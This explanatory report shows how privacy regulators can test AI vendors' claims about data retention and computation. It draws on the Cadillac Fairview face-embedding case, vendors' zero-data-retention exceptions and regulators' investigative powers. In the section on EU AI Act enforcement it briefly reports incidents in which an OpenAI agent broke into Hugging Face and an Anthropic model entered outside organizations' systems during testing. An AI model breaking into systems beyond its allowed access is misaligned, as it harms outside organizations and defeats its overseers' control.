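# How regulators can check what an AI system retains and computes

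## What vendors say about data, and where an AI system can keep it

Cadillac Fairview, which owns shopping malls across Canada, told privacy regulators that the cameras in its mall directories kept only anonymous estimates of visitors' age and gender. The regulators found about five million numerical descriptions of faces on a contractor's server, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

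Companies often say that their AI systems delete the personal data people put in, store only anonymous numbers, do not train on customers' data, or do not recognize faces. Privacy law in Canada and Europe covers information about identifiable people, so a system that really keeps only anonymous figures may fall outside it. Outsiders can rarely check these claims, because any copies of the data sit on machines that the company or its suppliers control.

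A vendor is the company that builds or operates an AI system, and a deployer is an organization that uses the system on its own customers, staff or visitors. In the malls, Cadillac Fairview was the deployer, and Mappedin, the contractor that supplied the directory software, was the vendor. A regulator may get answers from either, and neither necessarily knows everything the system does.

### A face at a kiosk

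The directories were touch-screen maps with a small camera behind the glass. When the software detected a face, it held that part of the picture for a few milliseconds in working memory, which a computer constantly overwrites. In that time it estimated how likely the face was to belong to each of eight age groups, and whether it was male or female. It also converted the face into an embedding, to tell apart two people standing at the same screen. Then it overwrote the picture. Cadillac Fairview's account was accurate up to this point, since the software kept no picture after processing it, except during a test period.

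For each face, the kiosk sent Mappedin's servers the embedding, along with the age and gender estimates, a random identifier for the face, the directory, the camera, the mall and the time. Mappedin's database held 5,061,324 embeddings, from an unknown number of people. The company described the server as decommissioned, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that it was easy to reactivate and still held all the data.

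An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a face, a text or another input, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Real embeddings often have a hundred numbers or more, but this example uses three. Suppose one photograph of Anna gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), a second gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), and a photograph of Ben gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The distance between two embeddings is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. For the two photographs of Anna, that is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.14. For Anna's first photograph and Ben's, it is √(0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1²), or about 1.07. Software that counts any distance below 0.6 as the same person would match Anna's photographs with each other but not with Ben's.

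There is no name in such a list, and no picture. But anyone who has the same model and a photograph of Anna can compute her embedding and search the database for close neighbours. This is linking, and it is why the Canadian regulators treated the embeddings as sensitive personal information, although they found no evidence that either company had tried to identify anybody. (Inversion, which reconstructs the original face or text from its embedding, is a separate danger.)

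### A prompt to a chatbot

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy authorities, describes what usually happens to a prompt. The user types into a website or app, which sends the text to the vendor's servers. There the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, and the model produces a reply one token at a time. The vendor may log the prompt and the reply to find errors. It may also add them to a training set later, often after some filtering and anonymization.

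Other copies come from features that make the service fast and convenient. As a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, which the vendor can cache to avoid repeating the work when a later prompt begins with the same text. For a chatbot to answer from the deployer's documents, the deployer can store them, with their embeddings, in a searchable database called a vector store. If the chatbot calls an outside tool, it sends text to another company, which has its own retention rules.

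Vendors publish a good deal about how long these copies last. The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products. These are the vendors' own statements, so they also need to be checked.

| Where the copy sits | What it holds | Stated period |
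|---|---|---|
| Cache on the machines that run the model | Encrypted intermediate numbers | Up to 24 hours (OpenAI) |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, replies, automated risk labels | Up to 30 days by default (OpenAI) |
| File library | Uploads saved separately from a chat | Until the user deletes the file itself (OpenAI) |
| Backup | Library files after deletion | Up to 30 more days (OpenAI) |
| Human-review store | Chats that reviewers have read | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat (Google) |
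| Safety records | Flagged chats, and the scores that flagged them | Up to two years for chats, seven for scores (Anthropic) |
| Training pipeline | De-identified chats, if the user allows it | Up to five years (Anthropic) |

Google's reviewers include staff of outside service providers. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to them. This gives the user some protection, but it is also why deleting the chat does not delete the reviewed copy.

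Even "zero data retention", an option that some business customers can get, allows some data to be kept. At OpenAI it keeps customers' content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but the 24-hour cache can still operate, and features such as file storage and vector stores can still save content. An image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material still goes to manual review. The terms also vary by product and by model. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic was requiring 30 days' retention from business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, on the grounds that some attacks only show up across several requests. OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect such patterns without seeing the prompts. The system did not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans. Whether a vendor keeps data may therefore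 depend on the customer, even when the model is the same.

### Training, weights and access

The last place where data can stay is the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them. The model predicts the next token of a text, and a formula scores how far the prediction was from the real token. This score is the loss. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

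new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.02, the ratio is 2. With a step size of 0.001, the program then lowers the weight by 0.002. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The accumulated adjustments can make particular passages of the text recoverable from the model, even though the program never stores a copy of the text there. This is called memorization.

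Answering a prompt does not ordinarily change a model's weights. A user's words affect the weights only if someone later puts those words in a training set. Once a model has been trained on them, deleting the stored text does not reverse the changes to the weights. Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat will not be used in future training, but that the data will remain in models it has already trained.

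An overseer with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. An overseer with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. France's privacy regulator, CNIL, uses the same division in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guide to deciding whether a model contains personal data under the EU's main privacy law. Following an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the guide treats an ordinary model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify people from the weights or extract their data by querying the model.

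White-box access to a model does not include access to the rest of the system that runs it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect all its weights, but this won't show them what a company running the same model writes to its logs.

### Claims about keeping and claims about computing

Cadillac Fairview made two kinds of claim. It said that "[n]o information other than the anonymous output data is retained", which is a retention claim, about what data is kept, in what form, where, by whom and for how long. It also said that the software detected faces but had no facial recognition capabilities, which is a computation claim, about what a system works out from its input, or how.

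Even a strict claim about what a system retains can be true while a claim about what it computes is false. This would be the case for a kiosk that recognized every visitor by name and deleted the name a second later. In the malls, the software contained a face recognizer, FaceNet, which produced the embeddings, but apparently nobody used it to find out who a visitor was. "We do not identify people" would have been a fair description of the practice, but "The software cannot recognize faces" was wrong about what the software could do. "We do not train on your data" is mainly a retention claim, since training is one way a system retains data.

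To test a vendor's claim about what a system retains, an overseer has to look for copies of the data, including in places the vendor did not mention. Finding no copies proves little about what the system computed, so to test a claim about computation, the overseer has to examine the processing itself.

### How a statement can be false without a lie

Most of what went wrong in the mall case was mundane. Mappedin could not tell investigators why the database held identifiers and embeddings, because the person responsible for the code had left. Its contract with Cadillac Fairview mentioned webcams but not the face-analysis software, so someone reading it would not have known to ask about the software. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020), Cadillac Fairview said it had not known the database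 existed. That is believable, but it means the company had assured regulators about a system it had not looked into.

Mappedin kept sixteen one-hour videos from a calibration exercise before the launch, including three for which someone had left the microphone on.

Companies also tend to describe a system's design instead of the running system. Cadillac Fairview first told the regulators that the software relied on an open-source program for estimating age and gender, which was true but incomplete. It later submitted an opinion by an engineering professor, who concluded that the software reported no personal information. The professor had worked from material that the company's lawyers supplied, including parts of the code, and had not considered the stored records. The conclusion was probably reasonable given that material.

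A vendor's statement can also be true when made but become false because of someone else's actions. OpenAI's normal policy is to delete a chat within 30 days after the user does. In 2025 a court order in a lawsuit by the *New York Times* overrode that policy, and VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that the company had confirmed it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI's stated policy makes an exception for legal requirements, though this plainly surprised many users.

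### Grades of evidence

Honest people can make false statements, so an overseer has to ask what evidence supports a statement. It helps to sort that evidence into six grades, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest evidence is the vendor's own statement, in a policy, a lawyer's letter or an interview. Interviews are the best of these because the regulator can ask an engineer follow-up questions. The next weakest is a document, such as a contract, a design specification or a retention schedule. A document that predates the dispute is better evidence than one written for the regulator, but any document can be out of date and describe more or less than the company actually does. Cadillac Fairview's privacy policy sought consent for location-based offers that the company was not making. Small print can also qualify a document's main claim. For one of its main request types, the summary table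 in OpenAI's documentation lists the retention of saved responses as "None, see below for exceptions", and the notes below give a default of 30 days.

In a demonstration, the vendor runs the system while the overseer watches. This shows that the system can behave as described on inputs and settings the vendor chose. An inspection goes further because the overseer examines the code, configuration or stored data of the system in actual use. Inspection revealed the five million embeddings.

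In an independent test, the overseer, or an expert the overseer picks, chooses the inputs and measures the result. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how four Canadian regulators did some of this in their inquiry into ChatGPT. Investigators received written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed its employees, and used the product in a government laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, where they tried account creation and the data-export tool, among other features. Because they had only a user's black-box access, their tests are good evidence of what users encounter but weak evidence of what the servers keep. For a retention claim, inspecting the right database can therefore outweigh any number of such tests.

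CNIL expects most vendors that call a model anonymous to attack it themselves and record the results. Until someone repeats the attack, the regulator has only the vendor's account of it. CNIL also notes that a model may have memorized training data even if a quick test extracts none.

The strongest grade is technical proof, where hardware or mathematics, rather than the vendor's good faith, ties the claim to the running system. One example is attestation, a signed report from a processor that identifies the code it is running. Its strength depends on whether the hardware is sound and whether somebody has read the code. It also covers only the machine that signed it, so it would not show that another server had already logged a prompt on the way in.

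## Turning a vendor's statement into claims that can be tested

Before an overseer can test the statement "We do not retain your data", someone must settle what "we", "retain" and "your data" mean. A vendor may read the statement narrowly and a customer broadly, both sincerely. The overseer's first job is therefore to break it into smaller claims, each of which some observation could contradict. An overseer cannot investigate a statement like "We take privacy seriously", because nobody can describe an observation that would contradict it.

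### Six questions

1. Which data? The overseer lists the inputs, the outputs and whatever the system computes from them, such as embeddings, summaries, safety scores and cached numbers, along with metadata such as times and account names. A stored item that the vendor left off the list shows the claim to be false.
2. Who holds it? The list should name the vendor, the deployer and every supplier that receives a copy. The claim fails if data reaches a company that is not on it.
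3. For how long? A period needs a length and an event that starts the clock. One record older than the limit is enough to refute the claim.
4. With what exceptions? The vendor should list them all and count the records that each one now covers. The claim fails if the vendor is keeping a record for some other reason.
5. In which product, and with which settings? The claim fails if the account in question is on a different plan, or if someone has switched the option off.
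6. Since when? A change log with a later date would contradict the answer. So would a surviving older record, if the vendor says it deleted those too.

The table applies these questions to five common statements. The third column gives one possible wording, and the 60 seconds is an example.

| Statement | What is unclear | A version that can fail | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not retain your data" | Whether it covers derived data, suppliers and working memory | 60 seconds after the reply, neither the vendor nor any supplier holds the prompt, the reply or anything computed from them | A made-up record sent yesterday turns up in a log, cache, index or backup |
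| "Deleted within 30 days" | What starts the clock, and whether backups and legal holds count | 31 days after a user presses "delete", no copy exists anywhere, including in backups | An older deleted record, or a court order that forbids deletion |
| "Not used for training" | Which models, and whether feedback and flagged chats count | Since a given date, nobody has used this customer's prompts to adjust the weights of any model, including safety classifiers | The customer's text in a training set, or a program that copies logs into one |
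| "Stored only in anonymous form" | Who is unable to identify people, and with what other information | Nobody who has the records, the model and a photograph of a person can find that person's record | An expert links a stored record to a known person |
| "Processed on the device" | Whether results and derived data leave the device | The device sends out nothing that it computed from the input | An embedding, score or transcript in the device's network traffic |

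In the Cadillac Fairview malls, "processed on the device" would have been true of the pictures but not of the embeddings.

The training row includes feedback because vendors' exceptions often cover it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic can still train on feedback and safety-flagged material from consumers who have opted out of training.

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

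Three large vendors offer zero data retention to businesses whose software sends prompts through an API, an interface for programs, but they define it differently. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage, as opposed to working memory) once it has returned the response. OpenAI's definition covers the abuse-monitoring logs and, for eligible types of request, any content that a feature would otherwise save in order to work. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that customers must change several settings and avoid certain features to achieve it.

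These are the exceptions that the three vendors published between late October and early December 2026:

| Exception | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring | Flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review | May log prompts, and for some advanced models responses too |
| Legal duties | May keep data where the law requires it | May keep abuse logs longer where the law requires it | None stated |
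| Cached content | Intermediate numbers, in memory until the cache expires | Encrypted intermediate numbers for up to 24 hours | In memory and in lasting storage, up to 24 hours each, unless the customer turns caching off |
| Stored files and conversations | Files until deletion or a set expiry date | Files and conversations until deletion | Conversations in one API, unless the customer opts out in each request |
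| Particular features | Batch jobs 29 days, code-execution data up to 30 | Spoken replies one hour, background responses about 10 minutes | Search queries up to 3 days, Maps prompts and output 30, Deep Research sessions 7 |
| Particular models | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors normally need 30 days' retention | May withdraw the option for a model by written notice to a customer | May be impossible with some advanced features |

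Customers cannot turn off the storage for Google's Search, Maps and Deep Research features except by not using them.

Developers can easily trigger some of these exceptions by accident. Anthropic's basic web search tool is eligible for zero data retention, but versions since February 2026 filter results by running code, and code execution is not eligible. A developer who moves to the newer tool loses the protection for that data unless they change a setting.

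The terms also change. In October 2025 Google Cloud told customers that they had to disable caching to get zero data retention. A year later it distinguished caching in memory from caching in lasting storage, and let customers turn off only the second. An overseer should save a dated copy of the terms, because the vendor's page may change before a hearing.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot that helps customers report accidents. Customers describe what happened and upload police reports. A contractor built the chatbot on Anthropic's API. The insurer tells a privacy regulator, "Our assistant does not retain customer data. It runs with zero data retention."

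The regulator starts by asking what data there is. The insurer lists messages, replies, uploaded reports and a summary that the model writes each night for the claims staff. The insurer keeps the summaries because it needs them to pay claims. The first sentence of its statement is therefore too broad, and only the messages, replies and uploaded reports are still in dispute.

Three companies could hold those: the insurer, the contractor and Anthropic. If the insurer had bought access to the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon would process the data, and the regulator would need Amazon's terms instead of Anthropic's.

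The regulator next lists the retention periods and exceptions. Anthropic's promise covers ordinary messages once it has returned the response. But the contractor saves the police reports with the Files API, which keeps them until someone deletes them or they expire. The contractor also writes the summaries as batch jobs, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block features the promise doesn't cover. Requests that use them succeed, so neither the insurer nor the contractor would see an error. A description of a violent accident might also trigger a safety classifier, and Anthropic could then keep it for up to two years.

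Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each organization's account, and the contractor may have a second account for testing. The arrangement also doesn't cover customer messages that staff paste into Anthropic's web console. The insurer signed up only on March 1, 2026, after a two-month pilot with real customers.

The regulator can now replace the insurer's two sentences with these claims:

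- Since March 1, 2026, every request from the chatbot has gone through an account with zero data retention switched on. Account settings or request logs could show otherwise. There is also a quick check: Anthropic's system rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from accounts that lack the required retention. If such a request succeeds, retention is probably on, unless the customer has a special arrangement.
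- Anthropic holds no police reports from closed claims. A list of the account's stored files could refute this.
- No batch job has contained customers' messages in the past 29 days. The contractor's code or bills could refute this.
- The contractor keeps no messages in its error logs. The regulator could send a message containing an invented name, cause an error and search the logs for the name.
- Nobody still has messages from the pilot. One surviving message would refute this.

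The third claim is false on the facts the insurer gave, and the second is false unless someone has been deleting the reports. The contractor can make both true without changing vendors by sending each PDF in the request itself, which Anthropic's terms do cover, and writing the summaries through ordinary requests instead of batches.

### How a court order made a true statement false

OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days shows why the date and the exceptions matter. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) reports that the order covered even data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws required it to erase. Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained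 a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In June, a second judge, Sidney Stein, refused OpenAI's request to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright.

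OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI said it never stored. Zero data retention therefore has an advantage over a promise to delete later, because a court cannot order a company to preserve data it does not have.

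OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required it to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving output from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the requests came from. The stipulation set no date for deleting any of this data. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the retained data ran from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could see it, and that it would not hand it to the *Times* "at this time".

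So if a Plus user in Ohio deleted a chat on June 1, 2025, OpenAI still had it in November. If a Plus user in France deleted one the same day, OpenAI no longer had to keep it. A chat the Ohio user deleted on November 1 should have been gone by December, unless the account was linked to a listed domain.

The plaintiffs also won access to other logs. In January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified chat logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), which reported that OpenAI keeps tens of billions in the ordinary course of business. In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. A list of who holds users' chats may therefore need to include the vendor's opponents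 in lawsuits.

An overseer should ask whether any court order or legal hold now suspends deletion, and require the vendor to report new ones. A vendor may be barred from disclosing some orders, but it can usually say whether its published deletion period is still accurate.

### Where this step goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to accept the vendor's definitions. Cadillac Fairview did not regard embeddings as personal information, so it would have sincerely left them out of an answer about "personal information". Whether embeddings are anonymous in law is a separate question. It is better to ask for every field in the database, with a sample of real records, and decide afterwards which fields are personal. Similarly, OpenAI's zero data retention applies to "customer content". It does not change the audit logs, which record events such as changes to users and projects, according to OpenAI's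 *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*.

The word "store" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic treats its prompt cache as compatible with zero data retention because the cache holds intermediate numbers in memory. It treats another feature, which holds the text of a conversation in memory for up to an hour after its last use, as incompatible. Both choices are reasonable, but a customer could not guess them from the word "zero". Under Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrangement, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Sealed safety data goes to storage that the customer controls, so an overseer who asks only whether Anthropic stores the data will miss that copy.

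Overseers also tend to ask about raw inputs and forget what the system computes from them. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. A result might be only a score, but if it marks someone's message as being about self-harm, it is sensitive even when the message isn't kept.

The *Times* case may contain a larger example. OpenAI had argued that retrieving and anonymizing chats for the plaintiffs would be burdensome. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Sizov, 2026) reports the newspapers' allegation that the company had already built a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations before the lawsuit began. World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reported that OpenAI called the newspapers' accusations "blatantly false". Whoever is right, it takes little effort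 to ask a vendor for a list of every dataset it has made from users' chats, including anonymized ones.

Vendors' statements also often leave out contractors. A vendor can truthfully say "we keep nothing" while a supplier keeps a copy. When a model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may log the address, which can reveal what the user was asking about. The overseer should trace one real request from the user's screen to the reply and list every company whose machines it passes through. The overseer then needs answers to the six questions for each company.

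## Legal powers to demand documents, data and access

A vendor can refuse to answer the six questions, or answer them without having its engineers check the response. A customer then has only the rights in its contract. Regulators can compel answers, but only from certain companies and for certain purposes. For example, a privacy regulator can ask what happened to a customer's chat. The European Commission can demand the source code of a large AI model, but only to enforce the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models mostly concern documentation, copyright and serious risks.

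### What each power can reach

The mildest power is to ask written questions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can order a company to answer questions in writing and under oath, even if it doesn't suspect the company of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Among other things, it asked how they used and shared personal information from conversations. Written answers cover only what a company knows or takes the trouble to find out. Cadillac Fairview did not know about the database of embeddings, so it could have given a wrong answer about its databases in good faith. Penalties for careless answers help reduce this problem. A formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information,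 and a company remains responsible for the answers its lawyers submit.

A demand for documents gives a regulator records written before the dispute, such as supplier contracts, retention schedules, bug reports and the change log of a deletion script. It works best when it names systems and dates, because a company is likely to contest the scope of a demand for "all documents about retention". The regulator cannot obtain a document that nobody wrote. For instance, OpenAI released the models behind the early ChatGPT before it had finalized a formal retention and deletion policy, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

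Compelled interviews let regulators learn what people know but never wrote down. Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets the Privacy Commissioner summon witnesses and question them under oath. The UK regulator used to be able to require a company to make staff available for interview only if they were willing. Under 2025 amendments, it can summon current and former staff when it suspects a breach. Access to former staff matters because current staff may not be able to explain past decisions. In the mall case, nobody still at Mappedin could explain why the database held embeddings.

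The same amendments let the UK regulator order a company to commission an expert's report on a technical question. The company pays for the report and nominates the expert, but the regulator can reject the nominee. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK data watchdog to use new powers* that a senior official told lawmakers these powers would help it regulate AI companies. An expert report suits work that would take the regulator's own staff months, such as tracing a prompt through 40 internal services. But the company controls much of what the expert sees. The engineering professor in the mall case reached a reasonable conclusion from incomplete material, so the regulator's order should list the systems and records the expert must examine.

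Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives regulators access to premises and data-processing equipment, under procedures that national law sets. The servers may be in a rented data center on another continent, so an employee's logged-in computer is often the most useful thing in the office. Under section 70 of Ireland's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, which enforces the EU's AI Act there, an officer may operate computers found on the premises and require people to hand over passwords.

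An Irish officer can also copy records, which the Act defines to include data, algorithms and code, "whether claimed as confidential or not". Officers may acquire samples of an AI product under a cover identity, including remotely, and the Act treats a cloud service as a product. They could therefore open an account as an ordinary customer, so the vendor could not give that account special treatment. Section 70 also forbids people to give officers information that they know is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, but the clause that creates criminal offences mentions only obstruction and non-compliance.

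The most intrusive power is access to the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out what it can ask for:

- use of the model through an API or through the vendor's internal tools
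- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it.

Evaluators can have as much access as the vendor's own employees, or more, and the vendor may not add restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the vendor to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which stops the vendor from studying the test questions. However, evaluators checking a retention claim cannot learn what the vendor normally logs from a session with logging switched off, so they would need a second, ordinary account.

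### Powers by jurisdiction

The Canadian provinces of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own privacy laws for private companies, and California has a privacy act and an agency to enforce it. The table lists the main investigation powers in these places, alongside those already described.

| Law | What the regulator can demand | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: PIPEDA | Records, sworn testimony, entry and copies, in investigations (s. 12.1) and audits (s. 18) | The federal Commissioner can recommend changes but not order them |
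| Alberta and British Columbia: Personal Information Protection Acts | Records and testimony (s. 38 of each Act) | Both regulators can make binding orders (s. 52 of each) |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act | Inquiries into a company's practices (s. 81) | The regulator can make binding orders (s. 83) |
| EU: GDPR | Information, audits, personal data, premises and equipment (Art. 58(1)(a), (b), (e), (f)) | Reaches suppliers that process data for another company |
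| EU: AI Act | Documents and information (Art. 91); access to models, including source code (Art. 92) | Aimed at vendors of general-purpose models |
| Ireland: Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 | Entry, copies, code, passwords and samples (s. 70); help with joint inspections (s. 76) | Each part starts on a date that a minister sets by order |
| UK: Data Protection Act 2018, as amended | Information and documents (s. 142); assessments and expert reports (s. 146); interviews (s. 148A); entry (s. 154 and Schedule 15) | Forced entry needs a judge's warrant |
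| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | Written reports (s. 6(b)); documents, answers and testimony (s. 20) | The FTC must ask a court to enforce a demand |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | Records and testimony (Civil Code § 1798.199.65); audits, with or without notice (regulations, § 7304) | Exempts many small businesses |

Canada's federal Commissioner can investigate extensively but has little power to make companies act on the findings. If a company rejects a recommendation, someone has to take the matter to the Federal Court. This is one reason for the joint investigations in this report, since the provincial regulators can make orders.

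The federal government introduced Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. According to *Bill C-36* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's review of the bill against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, it would keep PIPEDA's powers to compel records, enter business premises and talk to people there, and would add binding orders and financial penalties. A new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, inside a larger digital safety commission, would take over investigations from the Privacy Commissioner. Companies would also have to run a privacy management program and hand over its components on request, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

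The bill could complicate checks by making it an offence to re-identify de-identified information, with exceptions for purposes such as security testing. Linking a supposedly anonymous embedding to a person might count as re-identification, so before starting, an outside expert would want a lawyer to confirm that an exception applied.

Bill C-36 is not yet law. Its official status page, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), listed no second-reading debate as of July. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) put the law's likely start at about 2030. Until then, a Canadian overseer should plan around PIPEDA.

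### How the EU has begun to enforce the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to use Articles 91 and 92 since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, the office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for concerns the dialogues do not resolve. Vendors of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so an overseer should check which model version a statement concerns before relying on the Act.

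The first formal requests went out within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

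On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission may use its investigative powers to gather evidence before it opens formal proceedings, which add the prospect of a fine.

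### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the vendor places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers told Euronews that the Commission therefore has no power over the summer's tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were asking how far the Act's powers extend, just after Google disclosed a similar incident. If the lawyers are right, a vendor could answer a demand for access by saying that the model is only a test version.

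People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that already sells a powerful model has a duty to assess the model's risks, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well it does so. The Commission would be enforcing that duty rather than regulating the test.

The second reply is that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and a model breaking into real companies' servers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly.

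Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. This matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

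The Commission's position seems strongest where the tested model, or a closely related one, was already on sale, and weakest for a research model that stayed inside the company. A court may have to settle the matter.

The dispute matters less for privacy claims, because the GDPR has no general exclusion for product testing and applies whenever a company within its reach processes personal data. If engineers feed customers' chats to an unreleased model, a privacy regulator can still demand the logs.

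### Choosing a power

A sensible approach is to work out what evidence would disprove the claim, then use the mildest power that can obtain it. To check that the insurer's accident chatbot has had zero data retention on since March 1, the regulator can ask for the account settings and their change history. To check that the contractor's error logs contain no customer messages, it needs a copy of the logs, because the contractor may never have checked them. To check that nobody still has messages from the pilot, it would do best to interview the people who ran the pilot about where they put things, then search those places. It would need access to a model only if someone had trained one on the messages.

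The law sometimes requires regulators to request documents before they seek access to a system. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model's compliance only where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A regulator that has not first requested documents may also have trouble persuading a court that a search was necessary.

Starting gently gives the vendor warning, and even an honest vendor's records can disappear before it replies. If an abuse-monitoring log lasts 30 days and the vendor has 30 days to reply, all the entries from the day of the request may be gone by the time the reply arrives. The regulator should therefore secure a sample of the records first, or demand that the vendor preserve them. The Irish Act lets officers secure records and equipment for later inspection. Any demand to preserve records should be narrow. The order in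 the *New York Times* case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and it would be embarrassing for a privacy regulator to do the same to check a deletion claim. A few test accounts and a week of logs will often be enough.

### What gets in the way

**Jurisdiction.** A company may argue that the regulator's law does not apply to it. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search engine from pictures on the web, made this argument against the UK regulator, which penalized it in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, by which time the regulator had spent more than three years on whether it could act. A regulator can save time by setting out the local connection in its first letter, for example the number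 of local users or a contract with a local deployer.

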